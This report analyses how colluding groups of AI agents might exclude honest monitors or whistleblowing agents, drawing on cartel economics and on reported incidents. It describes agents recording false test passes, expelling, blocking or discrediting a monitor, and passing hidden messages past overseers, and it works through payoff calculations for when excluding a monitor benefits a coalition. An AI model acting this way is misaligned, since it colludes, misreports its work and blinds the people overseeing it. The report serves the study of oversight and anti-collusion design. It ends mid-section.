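# When AI agent coalitions exclude honest monitors or whistleblowing agents

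## What it means for a coalition to exclude an honest agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task with some independence by taking actions and exchanging messages. Companies and researchers now run agents in groups, and the members often have some say over which agents they work with, believe or remove. Members that break the group's rules could use those powers against an agent that would report them, either a monitor assigned to watch the others or an ordinary agent that saw the offence. People outside the group would then lose their best source of information about what happens inside it.

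Settings where this could happen are becoming common. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more tasks in shared codebases, markets and other social systems, and suggests that interactions among agents could come to outnumber those that involve people. One example is the AI Village, a public experiment that Kozobarich followed as an outside observer and discusses in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Its organisers began with four agents and gave them a shared goal, memory files, a virtual computer each, and a group chat, email and shared documents for communication.

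Suppose a company has ten agents maintaining its payment software. Nine of them write, test and release changes. The tenth is a monitor that reads the shared message board and the record of changes, and sends a report to a human supervisor every evening. The rules forbid releasing a change before its tests have run, but the company scores the nine on how many changes they release. Three of the nine, A, B and C, start recording passes for tests that nobody ran, and they vouch for one another's work.

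### Coalitions and collusion

A, B and C are a coalition, meaning two or more agents that coordinate their choices for a shared aim. A coalition is not wrong in itself, and two agents that simply split a job between them are one. Collusion is coordination within a coalition that breaks the rules or harms the purpose of the wider system.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, a framework for auditing groups of agents, turn this into something measurable. Let F be the score that the designers intend the whole group to maximise. Let n stand for the choices the group makes in normal operation, s for the coalition's actual choices and r for a fixed baseline of choices by everyone else. For a threshold Δ greater than zero, the coalition is Δ-collusive if

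F(n) − F(s, r) ≥ Δ.

If the ten agents normally release 40 properly tested changes a day, and agents A, B and C reduce that to 31, the loss is nine, and the three are collusive for any threshold up to nine. Nakamura and colleagues also allow for members who are only partly committed to the coalition. An agent with a weight λ between 0 and 1 acts as if it were maximising (1 − λ)F + λC, where F is the group's aim and C is the coalition's hidden aim, so it serves only the group at λ = 0 and only the coalition at λ = 1.

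The inequality has a weakness, because three agents that merely coordinate badly could also lose the group nine changes a day. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also measure the coalition's advantage and use a language model to judge the conversation. A definition that doesn't require intent is still useful here. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that collusion has no universal definition, though the word usually means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense. They point out that intent is hard to ascribe to simpler AI systems, that existing law may not cover what the systems do, and that the usual distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold where agents communicate differently from humans. Colluders also need not be natural competitors, as firms in a cartel are, since A, B and C were supposed to cooperate and the problem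 is what they cooperate on.

### The monitor, the whistleblowing agent and the dissenting agent

Besides the monitor, two other honest agents might trouble this coalition. Agent D has an ordinary job, notices the false test results and writes to the supervisor, which makes it a whistleblowing agent. Agent E is a dissenting agent because it refuses to vouch for an untested change and objects on the message board, but tells nobody outside the group. The coalition knows about the monitor from the start, and the supervisor expects to hear from the monitor. The coalition may learn about D only after D's report has gone out, but E warns the coalition by objecting openly.

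A single episode can involve both dissent and something close to whistleblowing. In a research simulation described by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Anthropic's assistant Claude found that a new model appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude dissented by continuing to raise the matter inside the company after a fictional version of the chief executive told it to stop. It then came close to whistleblowing when it coached an employee on whistleblowing methods, though any disclosure would have been the employee's.

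Agents also dissented without whistleblowing in a real incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another during a security test found a way to share a message board. Roughly 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with Redwood Research, describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email an outside researcher, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that even considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others saw no way to report, and some took their concern to the message board as though it were the proper authority. METR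 relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so the count is approximate, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise finds no current evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

Calling D a whistleblowing agent extends a term meant for people. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from Peter Jubb's strict 1999 definition, which describes whistleblowing as "a deliberate non-obligatory act of disclosure" that gets onto the public record. The discloser is a person who has, or once had, privileged access to an organisation's information. The disclosure concerns actual, suspected or anticipated non-trivial wrongdoing that implicates the organisation and is under its control. It goes to an outside body that could put the wrongdoing right.

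D fails several of these conditions. It is not a person, and Slavkovik and colleagues accept that the definition may need amending on this point. If the designers have instructed D to report whatever it sees, its report is obligatory. Slavkovik and colleagues concede that what they propose for machines is, strictly speaking, closer to auditing, since present machines are built without awareness that their actions might be illegal or unethical. It is also unclear which organisation D belongs to, because an AI agent answers both to the company that made it and to the people who use it. Finally, D's report goes to a supervisor inside the company and never reaches the public record.

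The case that matters most here, in which D reports on other agents, is also the poorest fit. Slavkovik and colleagues call it perhaps the most difficult case to argue, because it is unclear what one agent learns about another. On their account, an agent may observe its peers' tasks and behaviour but has no access to their specifications. D can see that A skipped a test but may not be able to tell whether somebody told A to. The formal rule in their sketch of a reporting mechanism avoids this difficulty because it applies the word "whistleblowing" only to disclosures about an agent's producer.

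A looser definition, quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a whistleblower as a member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to anyone who may be able to act on them. It doesn't require a public record or an outside body, so D's message to the supervisor qualifies. This definition is more useful for groups of agents, where the person able to act will usually be the operator. A monitor still isn't a whistleblower under it, because watching and reporting is the monitor's assigned job. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes agents that only watch among its "whistleblower agents", but this report calls them monitors.

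### Four forms of exclusion

Exclusion is any act by other agents that stops an agent from seeing, being heard or taking part. It takes four forms, some much easier for an outsider to spot than others.

| Form | What A, B and C do to the monitor | What the group's records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | Win a vote to remove it, or switch off its account | A dated removal, often with a stated reason |
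| Blocking | Leave its questions unanswered and refuse it the test logs | Requests without replies |
| Passing over | Send their changes to another reviewer whenever the rules leave a choice | A shrinking share of reviews, with no single choice that looks wrong |
| Discrediting | Tell the other agents and the supervisor that its alerts are worthless | Messages about the monitor, then alerts that nobody opens |

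Expulsion needs a formal mechanism. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a game with one. In each round every agent must name another agent to remove, and any agent with enough votes against it is out. The group wins once few enough agents remain. Nobody in the game is a monitor or has done wrong, so it only illustrates the mechanism. The vote threshold matters a great deal. Among ten agents with equal votes, a simple majority is six, so A, B and C would have to persuade three others before they could expel anyone. An agent with the right permissions doesn't need a vote. The trade-press article *When AI Agents Clash* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents worked on one software project with incompatible instructions, initially unaware of each other, and ended up disabling the accounts of rivals, none of which was a monitor.

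An agent can block a monitor or pass it over without the support of a majority. Blocking means refusing to exchange messages or work with the monitor. An agent that passes the monitor over never refuses anything but chooses another agent each time a choice comes up, so the exclusion is visible only across many choices. *The Spiral of Attention* studied how attention concentrates in groups of language-model agents, across 32 sessions and 1,152 messages that agents could reply to. A similar count of who answers whom could show that a monitor gets less than its share of the conversation, but not why.

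Discrediting changes what other agents believe about the monitor, but leaves it connected and talking. It can also make the other forms of exclusion easier. For example, A, B and C need three more votes to expel the monitor, and those votes have to come from agents that have stopped trusting it.

### Hiding, capture and justified removal

A coalition can also keep a monitor from seeing something by hiding its own conduct, which differs from exclusion because it leaves the monitor's position unchanged. A, B and C are hiding if they arrange their false test results in a private chat that the monitor never had access to, but they exclude the monitor if they take away its access to the message board. Nakamura and colleagues built hiding into their experiments by giving some agents a secret channel alongside the public one that every agent belonged to. Hiding becomes exclusion when a coalition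 also moves the group's ordinary work into the private chat, which amounts to blocking the monitor because the board it can still access is no longer used.

Capture means winning the monitor over, so that it stays in place but stops reporting misconduct. In the notation above, the monitor's λ has risen. When a monitor is expelled, its evening report goes missing, but a captured monitor keeps sending reports that all is well. Idowu and colleagues cite research on human regulators who, after long dealings with an industry, adopt its way of thinking without noticing.

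Some removals are justified. A single faulty agent can spread errors through a group and make the whole task fail, so designers have good reason to let groups remove it. Removing an honest monitor differs partly in that the others would not have removed it if it had never reported anything about the coalition. That is hard to establish from a log. A more practical test is whether the group accepts a working replacement with the same access, since a group that removed a monitor because it was broken should have no objection to one.

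The definitions are harder to apply when a monitor is honest but not very good. Suppose a group votes out a monitor for repeated false alarms. The agents made 1,000 changes in a month, ten of which skipped their tests. The monitor caught nine of the ten, but it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 990 sound changes, or about 50, so only about 15 percent of its 59 alerts were correct. Anyone who counts false alarms will conclude that the monitor is useless, even though it found nearly every offence. A high share of false alarms is to be expected when offences are rare, and a coalition with other motives for removing the monitor can cite it as a respectable reason.

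Whether an alarm was false can be disputed. Nakamura and colleagues found that agents planned to collude in their messages and then often chose actions that were not collusive. A monitor reading the messages would raise an alarm, but a check of the actions would often clear the agents. False reports can still do harm, and Idowu and colleagues warn that checking them could overwhelm a system. The vote is an expulsion whatever the other agents' reasons, because the definition concerns only what they do. It is justified if somebody without a stake in the alerts has checked them and a better monitor takes over. If A, B and C counted the false alarms themselves, it looks like discrediting followed by expulsion.

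Suppose the other agents ignore a monitor because it is slow. It needs forty minutes to review a change, another reviewer needs two, and the rules let each agent choose. All nine choose the fast one. The supervisor is as badly informed as if they had plotted to avoid the monitor, but six of the nine have nothing to hide, so the pattern is no evidence of a coalition's intent. One could test for intent by speeding the monitor up, or by seeing whether agents avoid an equally slow reviewer that reports to nobody. Exclusion is hard to detect in this case because A, B and C can avoid the monitor by doing only what their honest colleagues also do.

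### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting coalitions to exclude honest agents rests on four premises.

1. The coalition gains from conduct that an honest agent would reveal.
2. Excluding that agent costs the coalition less than hiding from it, winning it over or behaving well.
3. Members of the coalition control, or can sway, a mechanism that decides who stays connected.
4. Nobody outside the group notices the exclusion or reverses it.

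If all four hold, exclusion benefits the coalition. To predict that exclusion will happen, we must also assume that agents tend to do what benefits their coalition, either because they reason their way to it or because training has rewarded it. Hammond and colleagues make the point about training in their discussion of market collusion, which AI systems may learn is profitable even though no developer intended it. The assumption is plausible but not trivial. On the message board that METR studied, agents repeatedly risked failing their own tasks to help the others, so assuming that each agent pursued its own score would have predicted their behavior badly.

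The premises also overlap, because any risk that an outsider notices the exclusion is part of what the coalition stands to lose by it. Let k be the effort of excluding the monitor, p the probability that an outsider finds out, and L the coalition's resulting loss. The total expected loss from exclusion is k + pL, which the coalition has to compare with the same kind of sum for hiding and for capture. The argument therefore needs only a small p, and the fourth premise, taken literally, is stronger than necessary.

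No known experiment has put a monitor among colluding agents, given them the means to exclude it, and recorded whether they did. The evidence for each premise is therefore indirect, and each premise needs a different kind of evidence.

Supporting the claim about gain would require measuring how much a coalition gains by colluding and how much of that it loses once an honest agent can report. Nakamura and colleagues have measured the gains from collusion, as has work on pricing algorithms and cartels. The loss depends on whether honest agents speak up, and METR's finding that none of them alerted a human is evidence against assuming they will. If honest agents stay silent, a coalition has nobody to exclude except an assigned monitor.

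Testing the claim about relative effort would require a comparison in which the same coalition can exclude an honest agent, hide from it, capture it or comply. The existing evidence covers only hiding, and it is scattered and mixed. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and others in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages 26 percent of the time while an equally capable overseer watched, against 18 percent for the weaker GPT-3.5. Those models are old, and if the trend held, hiding has become easier since. Yet the agents in the Hugging Face incident spent well over a day of mostly collective effort trying to make their cheating look legitimate to an automated scorer, and METR saw no general method succeed in the period it examined.

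The point about control of the mechanism needs evidence that agents hold such powers in real deployments and that they will use them on a peer. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) bears on the second. Its agents live off a shared lake and can vote to exile one another, and in seven of eight models they favoured their own survival over a peer's. The experimenters kept the ballot the same and varied only an accompanying note, so any change in the vote had to come from the note. Telling agents that the rules permitted exile, or that the exiled agent would leave unharmed, had little effect. Pressure on resources made them willing. No agent in the study was a monitor and no coalition had a secret to protect, but the result suggests that agents may not use a power to remove peers until they have something at stake, as A, B and C would if the evening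 report were honest.

Incident records and drills could show whether outsiders notice that an agent has been excluded. In the July 2026 incident, the first message appeared on the main message board on 8 July, and Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems on 13 July, which suggests that agents can organise for days before anyone stops them. A drill would be more exact. The company could take its monitor off the message board without warning and time how long the supervisor takes to ask about the missing evening report. Passing over would need a separate drill, because the report would still arrive on time but contain less.

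## When exclusion pays a coalition

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high instead of competing. Economists have long studied what holds cartels together and how they treat a firm that breaks the agreement. Their work helps show when a coalition gains by colluding and when it gains by excluding someone.

### Why a cartel holds together

Every member of a cartel has a reason to cheat. If three firms have agreed to charge $10, one of them can charge $9.90 and take most of the customers. If they traded only once, all three would reason this way and the agreement would fail. Repeated trading can sustain the agreement, because a firm that cheats today faces the same rivals tomorrow, and they can respond by cutting their own prices.

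The textbook condition for stability compares the two courses. Let π_C be a firm's profit in each round while collusion lasts, π_D its profit in the one round when it cheats, and π_P its profit in every later round, once the others have gone back to competing. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It reflects both the firm's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns π_C forever, which is worth π_C/(1 − δ) today. It therefore stays loyal if

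π_C/(1 − δ) ≥ π_D + δπ_P/(1 − δ),

which is the same as

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_P).

Suppose n equal firms share the profit of a monopoly, a firm that cheats takes all of it for one round, and competition then reduces everyone's profit to zero. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two firms can collude if δ is at least 0.5, but ten firms need 0.9, which is why economists usually expect large cartels to collapse.

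Conditions other than group size also matter, and Idowu and colleagues draw several from research on human cartels. Collusion is easier when the same few parties meet repeatedly and can see what the others do, when the stakes are high, and when newcomers find it hard to enter. Members also need a way to detect and punish cheating, and they benefit if outside monitoring is weak.

A, B and C, the three agents that vouch for one another's untested changes, meet most of these conditions. One of them would cheat by accepting the others' support and then not returning it. They work together every day and can see who vouched for what, so each can expect to lose the others' support if it cheats. However, the textbook condition covers only parties that share in the profits, not an agent that gains nothing from the collusion and might report it.

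### What an honest insider changes

Suppose, for illustration, that collusion earns a coalition 12 points a round. An honest insider has a 20 percent chance each round of causing the coalition to lose 100 points, for example by sending a report that gets its members retrained. The expected loss is 20 points a round, so the coalition does better not to collude. Now suppose it can exclude the insider. It loses 5 points a round without the insider's work, but the chance of the 100-point loss falls to 5 percent. Collusion then gains the coalition an average of 2 points a round.

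| Choice | Gain from collusion | Cost of exclusion | Expected loss | Net result per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave well | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collude with the insider present | 12 | 0 | 20 | −8 |
| Exclude the insider and collude | 12 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Exclusion has turned collusion from a loss into a small gain. But exclusion may itself attract attention. If it carries a one-off 30 percent chance of the same loss of 100, the coalition starts with an expected loss of 30 and needs 15 rounds, at a gain of 2 a round, to recover it.

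An impatient coalition would never recover it. Let G be the gain from collusion per round and q the risk that remains in each round. As before, k is the cost of exclusion, here paid every round, p the chance that an outsider notices it, and L the loss. Exclusion beats good behaviour if

(G − k − qL)/(1 − δ) > pL.

With the numbers above, 2/(1 − δ) must exceed 30, so δ must exceed 14/15, or about 0.93. At δ = 0.9, the future gains are worth only 20. If δ reflects only the chance that the group will work together for another round, the group must expect to last more than 15 rounds.

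The calculation also assumes that the coalition can absorb the loss and go back to colluding. Suppose instead that one report ends the coalition for good, for example because the supervisor shuts A, B and C down. If nobody notices the exclusion, a 5 percent risk per round gives the coalition 20 more rounds on average, worth 2 each, or 40 in total. The exclusion has a 70 percent chance of going unnoticed and a 30 percent chance of losing the coalition 100 at once. The attempt is therefore worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2, so even a perfectly patient coalition would do better to behave.

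The coalition's best choice depends heavily on how likely the insider is to report. If the chance were 8 percent a round instead of 20, the coalition would earn 4 by leaving the insider alone and 2 by excluding it. In this example, exclusion is worth considering only when the chance is above 10 percent. Agents as silent as those in the July 2026 incident would probably fall below that threshold, but a monitor that reports every evening would be well above it.

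Exclusion must also be better for the coalition than the alternatives. If A, B and C could hide their messages by giving up 4 a round, with the same 5 percent risk remaining, they would earn 3 a round without the gamble at the start, so they would choose to hide. Exclusion is more attractive when hiding is difficult, for instance because the monitor reads the test logs as well as what the agents write about them.

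A coalition can also pass the monitor over instead of expelling it, which needs no votes and is harder to notice. If that reduced the one-off chance of discovery from 30 percent to 3 percent, the coalition would make up its expected loss within two rounds. But passing the monitor over probably wouldn't reduce the continuing risk as much as expulsion does, because the monitor would still see some of the work.

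The example shows which quantities matter, but not how large they are. It also treats the coalition as a single decision-maker. Suppose A, B and C split the gain and the expected loss equally, but A alone does the work that the excluded insider used to do, which lowers A's payoff by 5. Each round, A ends up about 2.7 worse off than if all three had behaved, while B and C are each about 2.3 better off, so each member would prefer that another do the excluding.

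### Refusing to work with a price-cutter

Hatfield, Kominers and colleagues (2017), in *Collusion in Markets with Syndication*, model a cartel that solves this problem. They start with investment banks in the United States, which commonly charge 7 percent of the proceeds for selling a medium-sized company's shares to the public for the first time. Such uniform fees look like collusion, which is puzzling because many banks compete for the work, and since the 1990s the largest four have had only 40 to 50 percent of it. Hatfield and colleagues propose that the banks can collude because the one that wins a contract usually invites its rivals to share the work, in a group known as a syndicate.

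Each round of their model has four steps:

1. Every firm offers the buyer a price, and everyone sees the offers.
2. The buyer accepts one offer or none.
3. The winner offers each of the other firms a fee to join its syndicate.
4. Each firm accepts or refuses, and everyone sees who has joined.

Sharing the work saves money because a firm's costs rise faster than the amount of work it takes on. A firm that undercuts the agreed price can win the contract, but its rivals can then punish it by refusing to share the work, in the same round and before it has collected its profit.

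Hatfield and colleagues illustrate the model with an example that shows how strong this punishment can be. A job costs 1 in total if all the firms share it, but n if one of n equal firms does it alone. The buyer will pay up to 25, and δ is 0.75. Suppose twelve firms have agreed on a price of 17. Together they make a profit of 16 a round, so each makes about 1.33 on average, and that income is worth about 5.33 today. If a price-cutter could recruit partners at cost, it would make almost 16 in a single round, so cheating would be profitable. If everyone refuses to join, it must do the whole job at a cost of 12 and makes just under 5, which is less than it would make by staying loyal. In the stability condition, refusal leaves π_C unchanged and cuts π_D from about 16 to about 5.

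The general result follows from the same comparison. These values from the formula show that the highest price the firms can sustain first falls and then rises as their number grows.

| Number of firms | Highest price the cartel can sustain |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 8 | 15 |
| 12 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 21 |
| 21 or more | 25 |

With up to four firms, the ordinary threat of future competition is enough to sustain the cartel. That threat weakens as the cartel grows, but refusing to work with a firm that undercuts the cartel becomes a stronger punishment, because smaller firms find it more expensive to do the job alone.

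The firms still need a reason to refuse. A price-cutter can offer a fee well above what the work would cost them, and a firm that turned it down would give up profit in that round. Hatfield and colleagues argue that refusing is still in each firm's interest because of how the cartel responds. A firm that refuses receives a larger share of future profits, and the better the offer it turned down, the larger its reward. If any firm accepts, all of them return to full competition and earn nothing from then on.

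The same device could make up for what A loses by excluding the monitor. For example, B and C might vouch for more of A's changes in later weeks. They would need to see that A had really cut the monitor off, which is easy on a shared message board but harder if A can answer the monitor's questions in private.

In *Not from Concentrate*, Barry, Hatfield and colleagues (2023) apply the model to other industries in which rivals depend on one another. For example, an estate agent with few clients needs to stay on good terms with her rivals because nearly every sale she handles has a rival's client on the other side. The researchers suggest that courts should treat two kinds of behaviour as evidence of an agreement: refusing to deal with firms that cut prices, and rewarding firms that refuse. An investigator could look for the same combination in a group of agents. A monitor's unanswered questions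 might have an innocent cause, but the silence would be more suspicious if the agents that stopped answering then began to receive favours from A, B and C.

The model shows that such a cartel is possible, but not how many real markets work this way. Some economists have argued that the 7 percent fee reflects efficient contracts rather than collusion, and Barry and colleagues do not claim that refusals to cooperate have raised prices in any particular market.

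### The Nasdaq market makers

The Nasdaq stock market of the early 1990s provides direct evidence of firms pressuring a rival that departed from the group's practice. Its dealers, known as market makers, stood ready to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They profited from the difference, called the spread, at investors' expense. Dealers then quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that dealers avoided odd eighths, such as $20⅛, in many of the 100 Nasdaq stocks they studied. Barry and colleagues quote Christie and Schultz's conclusion that they could not imagine 40 to 60 dealers consistently doing this without an implicit agreement.

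The US securities regulator, the SEC, reported in 1996 that dealers followed a convention for quoting prices. If the dealers in a stock quoted spreads of 75 cents or more, they were supposed to quote only in even eighths, so the best buying and selling prices on the screen could never be less than 25 cents apart. Before May 1994, dealers followed the convention in more than 80 percent of the about 3,200 US stocks in Nasdaq's top tier. The average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers, and some had fifty or more. For fifty equal firms, the textbook condition requires a δ of at least 0.98, which is demanding but possible when dealers can respond to a rival's price within minutes.

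Dealers usually filled their customers' orders themselves, at the best price on the screen, even if a rival had posted that price. A dealer that narrowed the spread therefore reduced the income of all the others.

Dealers who broke the convention received complaints and harassing telephone calls. Callers told them they were unprofessional or ruining the market, and asked them to widen the spread again. Some traders sent messages over Nasdaq's trading system, and the SEC's *Appendix* to the report reproduces a few, including "NotFunny". Dealers occasionally refused to trade with an offender, which is blocking in the sense used here. The wider code of "professional" conduct included telling other dealers about customers' orders. A trader who ignored this code also risked losing information and business from other dealers.

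Traders testified that the calls worked, and the SEC found that the threat of harassment was generally enough. One trader said he had given way as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted". The dealers rarely had to refuse to trade, so enforcing the convention cost them little. The example above may therefore overstate the cost, at 5 a round, for a coalition whose target responds to pressure.

Some retaliation cost the retaliator more. In late May 1994, after newspapers had reported Christie and Schultz's findings, a few firms narrowed their spreads in Microsoft and other prominent stocks. One trader responded by narrowing the spread in Cisco. On a recorded call that the SEC quotes, he said he had done it to get back at a firm that had started the change in Microsoft. He knew this firm traded a lot of Cisco stock, and he was willing to reduce his own profits there to hurt it.

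The same dealers ignored the convention on Instinet, a private trading system where quotes were anonymous. They used odd and even eighths about equally often there, and about 85 percent of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. The SEC attributed this partly to anonymity, but more to the fact that prices on Instinet didn't affect what dealers charged the public. Dealers punished rivals for better prices on Nasdaq, where those prices cost them money, but not on Instinet.

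The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the market makers, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that. Senior traders had taught junior ones to follow the convention, and many described it as an ethic or a tradition. The SEC also found that some dealers took part much more than others. A group can evidently put pressure on members who break a convention without plotting to do so, because its members have learned that this is how things are done. This matters for AI agents, which may pick up habits from one another without discussing a plan.

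Outsiders were slow to intervene. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was responsible for policing the market, but its members included the market makers. In June 1990 one of its committees discussed the convention and the calls that enforced it. Seven of the nine committee members present worked for market-making firms, according to the SEC, and the committee decided that a trade association should deal with the matter. In 1992 a senior NASD executive recommended in a memo that the organisation support dealers who offered better prices and make clear that coercing them was against the rules. The NASD didn't investigate. When Christie and Schultz's study became public in 1994, the NASD hired economists, whom it called "our surrogates" in an internal memo, to attack the findings.

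One small dealer, Domestic Securities, did complain. In June 1994 it narrowed the spread in Intel from a quarter of a dollar to an eighth, and another market maker sent it the message "Pathetic". Domestic wrote to the NASD and enclosed a printout. The other firm replied that its trader had sent the message because Domestic had refused to trade. The NASD closed the case without checking its records, which showed that Domestic had bought 1,000 shares from that firm. It reopened the case only after the *Los Angeles Times* described Domestic's treatment that October. One of the three market makers involved received a letter of warning, the lightest penalty available.

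The convention weakened after investors sued and the Justice Department and the SEC opened investigations. By July 1995, the share of stocks that followed it had fallen from more than 80 percent to about 68 percent. Christie and Schultz had found the pattern without needing an excluded dealer to expose it, using price data that the dealers couldn't hide because they had to publish their quotes. The remaining 5 percent risk in the numerical example represents this kind of discovery.

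### How monitors differ from price-cutters

The Nasdaq dealers punished rivals for competing with them, not for reporting them. Domestic is a partial exception, since it both narrowed spreads and complained to the NASD. But the hostile remarks the newspaper quoted were all about Domestic's prices, and the SEC describes no retaliation for the complaint. The case is therefore good evidence that a group will pressure a member that reduces the group's profits, but only indirect evidence about how a group would treat an agent that might expose it.

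A price cut is also easier to identify than a whistleblower's report. It appears on the screen with the dealer's name beside it, and it immediately costs the other dealers money. A report may be private and doesn't harm the coalition until somebody acts on it, so a coalition that suspects an agent is whistleblowing may not know which one to exclude.

Threats may not work on a monitor either. In Hatfield and colleagues' model, a firm stays loyal because it wants future profits, so if the threat succeeds, nobody has to carry it out. A monitor whose only task is to report has no such profits to lose, so the coalition must actually cut it off to silence it, and take on the full burden of doing so. Cutting off a monitor can also achieve more than cutting off a price-cutter. A monitor that has lost access to the logs may have nothing to report, whereas a price-cutter that has lost its partners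 can still do the job at a higher cost. An agent with an ordinary job is closer to the estate agent with few clients. If it needs A to review its changes before it can finish its work, the prospect of losing that help might keep it quiet.

The cartel models also assume that each party knows what it wants and compares its options. Idowu and colleagues note that AI agents may collude without any internal state that corresponds to knowing about it. Training can sometimes produce the same behavior as deliberate calculation. They describe simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs, each setting its own price, learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. In another simulation, by Chica and colleagues, a penalty for pricing above the market average sharply reduced collusion, and a large enough penalty nearly eliminated it. Programs with no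 motive in the human sense can therefore respond to gains and losses much as the stability condition predicts. As Idowu and colleagues describe them, neither simulation included an agent that could report the others, so it remains unclear whether such programs would also learn to exclude one.

Language-model agents may be harder to predict. If they help one another to their own detriment, as in the July 2026 incident, they might accept a loss to exclude a monitor without asking for any reward, or they might equally help the monitor.

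Dealers also had a lasting identity, which AI agents may lack. A dealer that offended its rivals in May was still the same firm in June, with the same name and need to trade, whereas an operator can easily copy, modify or reset an AI agent. If A, B and C lose their memories after every task, they have no future gains to consider, so the initial expected loss of 30 will always outweigh a gain of 2. Shared notes or memory files would let them take future gains into account again. Memory also makes retaliation possible, and Idowu and colleagues warn that colluding agents may learn to recognise and punish those that have defected before.

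The monitor is just as easy to copy, which works against the coalition. A cartel that drives out a rival may be free of it for years, because new firms need staff, capital and customers, but a supervisor can start a new monitor in minutes. If the coalition has to exclude a new monitor every ten rounds, with the same 30 percent risk each time, each exclusion brings an expected loss of 30 and a gain of only 20.

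## Expulsion and blocking as sanctions that can be turned around

The argument's third premise is that a coalition controls, or can sway, a mechanism that decides who stays connected. Designers often build such mechanisms so that a group of agents can deal with a member that cheats. If the mechanism responds to votes and refusals rather than to evidence, A, B and C, the three agents that record false test results, could turn it against the monitor.

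### Why designers give agents these powers

Computer scientists proposed excluding misbehaving agents long before today's language models. *Friends No More* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2006) proposes a mechanism for open systems, where it is hard to control which agents join. Enforcing norms becomes harder as these systems grow more decentralised, so the agents themselves ostracise any agent that breaks a norm. In simulations, they couldn't always ostracise an offender completely, but the mechanism substantially reduced the number of victims.

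Three years later, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009), in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, explained why ostracism deters violations. An agent may break a norm because it benefits from doing so, but an ostracised agent can no longer interact with anyone, so it loses everything it would have gained from future interactions. Suppose cheating once is worth 10 to an agent that otherwise earns 2 a round. At a discount factor of 0.9, its future earnings are worth 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18 today, so certain ostracism deters it. If its peers carry out the threat only half the time, the expected loss falls to 9, which is less than the gain from cheating. Ostracism therefore works only if enough agents take part. The experiments varied the numbers of enforcers and violators and the shape of the network.

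This calculation does not depend on whether the ostracised agent has cheated, so an honest agent that earns 2 a round from working with others also loses 18 if the others cut it off.

Idowu and colleagues propose a graded scale of sanctions for AI agents caught colluding, from soft exclusion through temporary removal to permanent debarment, and also suggest taking away particular capabilities. Each measure has a human counterpart. For instance, the World Bank debarred the construction firm Colas Madagascar for two years for collusive and fraudulent practices in an airport project. The last column of the table shows what the same measures would do to a monitor.

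| Sanction | Effect on an agent that colluded | Effect if the target were the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Soft exclusion | It keeps working, but with fewer partners, on less valuable tasks and under closer scrutiny | It reviews only minor changes |
| Temporary removal | It is out for a fixed time or number of interactions | The coalition has a known period without a monitor |
| Permanent debarment | It cannot return after severe or repeated offences | The supervisor has to appoint a replacement |
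| Loss of capabilities | It loses a communication channel, shared memory or certain tools | It stays in the group but can't read the test logs |

In this scheme the platform imposes the sanctions, whereas Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues leave enforcement to peers. A coalition can use peer sanctions against a monitor directly, but to get the platform to sanction the monitor, it has to mislead the platform, for example with false claims about the monitor. Idowu and colleagues point out that it is extraordinarily difficult to trace a collusive outcome to its cause inside an AI system, and that sanctions without clear attribution risk being arbitrary. If the supervisor knows only that properly tested releases have fallen from 40 a day to 31, A, B and C could exploit that uncertainty by blaming the monitor for slowing everyone down.

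Voters don't always have a reason to misuse the power to exclude. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes a simulation with AI agents, modelled on an experiment that Feinberg and colleagues ran with people. Each of four agents receives 10 points a round and decides how many to put into a shared fund, which the experimenters double and divide equally. In one condition, agents can send anonymous notes about a group member to that member's future partners. In another, after reading the notes, they can also vote anonymously to exclude one participant from the coming round.

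Under the rules of this game, agents have reason to vote mainly against free riders. If three agents contribute everything and the fourth keeps its points, the three get 15 each and the free rider gets 25. By excluding it, the three would get 20 each. If instead three agents keep their points and only the fourth contributes, the three get 15 each. They would get only 10 each without the contributor, so even selfish agents do better by not excluding it.

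If the contributor is also a monitor that would report the other three, and each of them would expect to lose more than 5 points as a result, they gain by excluding it. Researchers call it antisocial punishment when group members penalize someone who cooperated. Free riders in the original game would need a motive other than points, such as revenge, to do this, but a coalition with something to hide has a selfish motive.

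### What a 70 percent threshold protects

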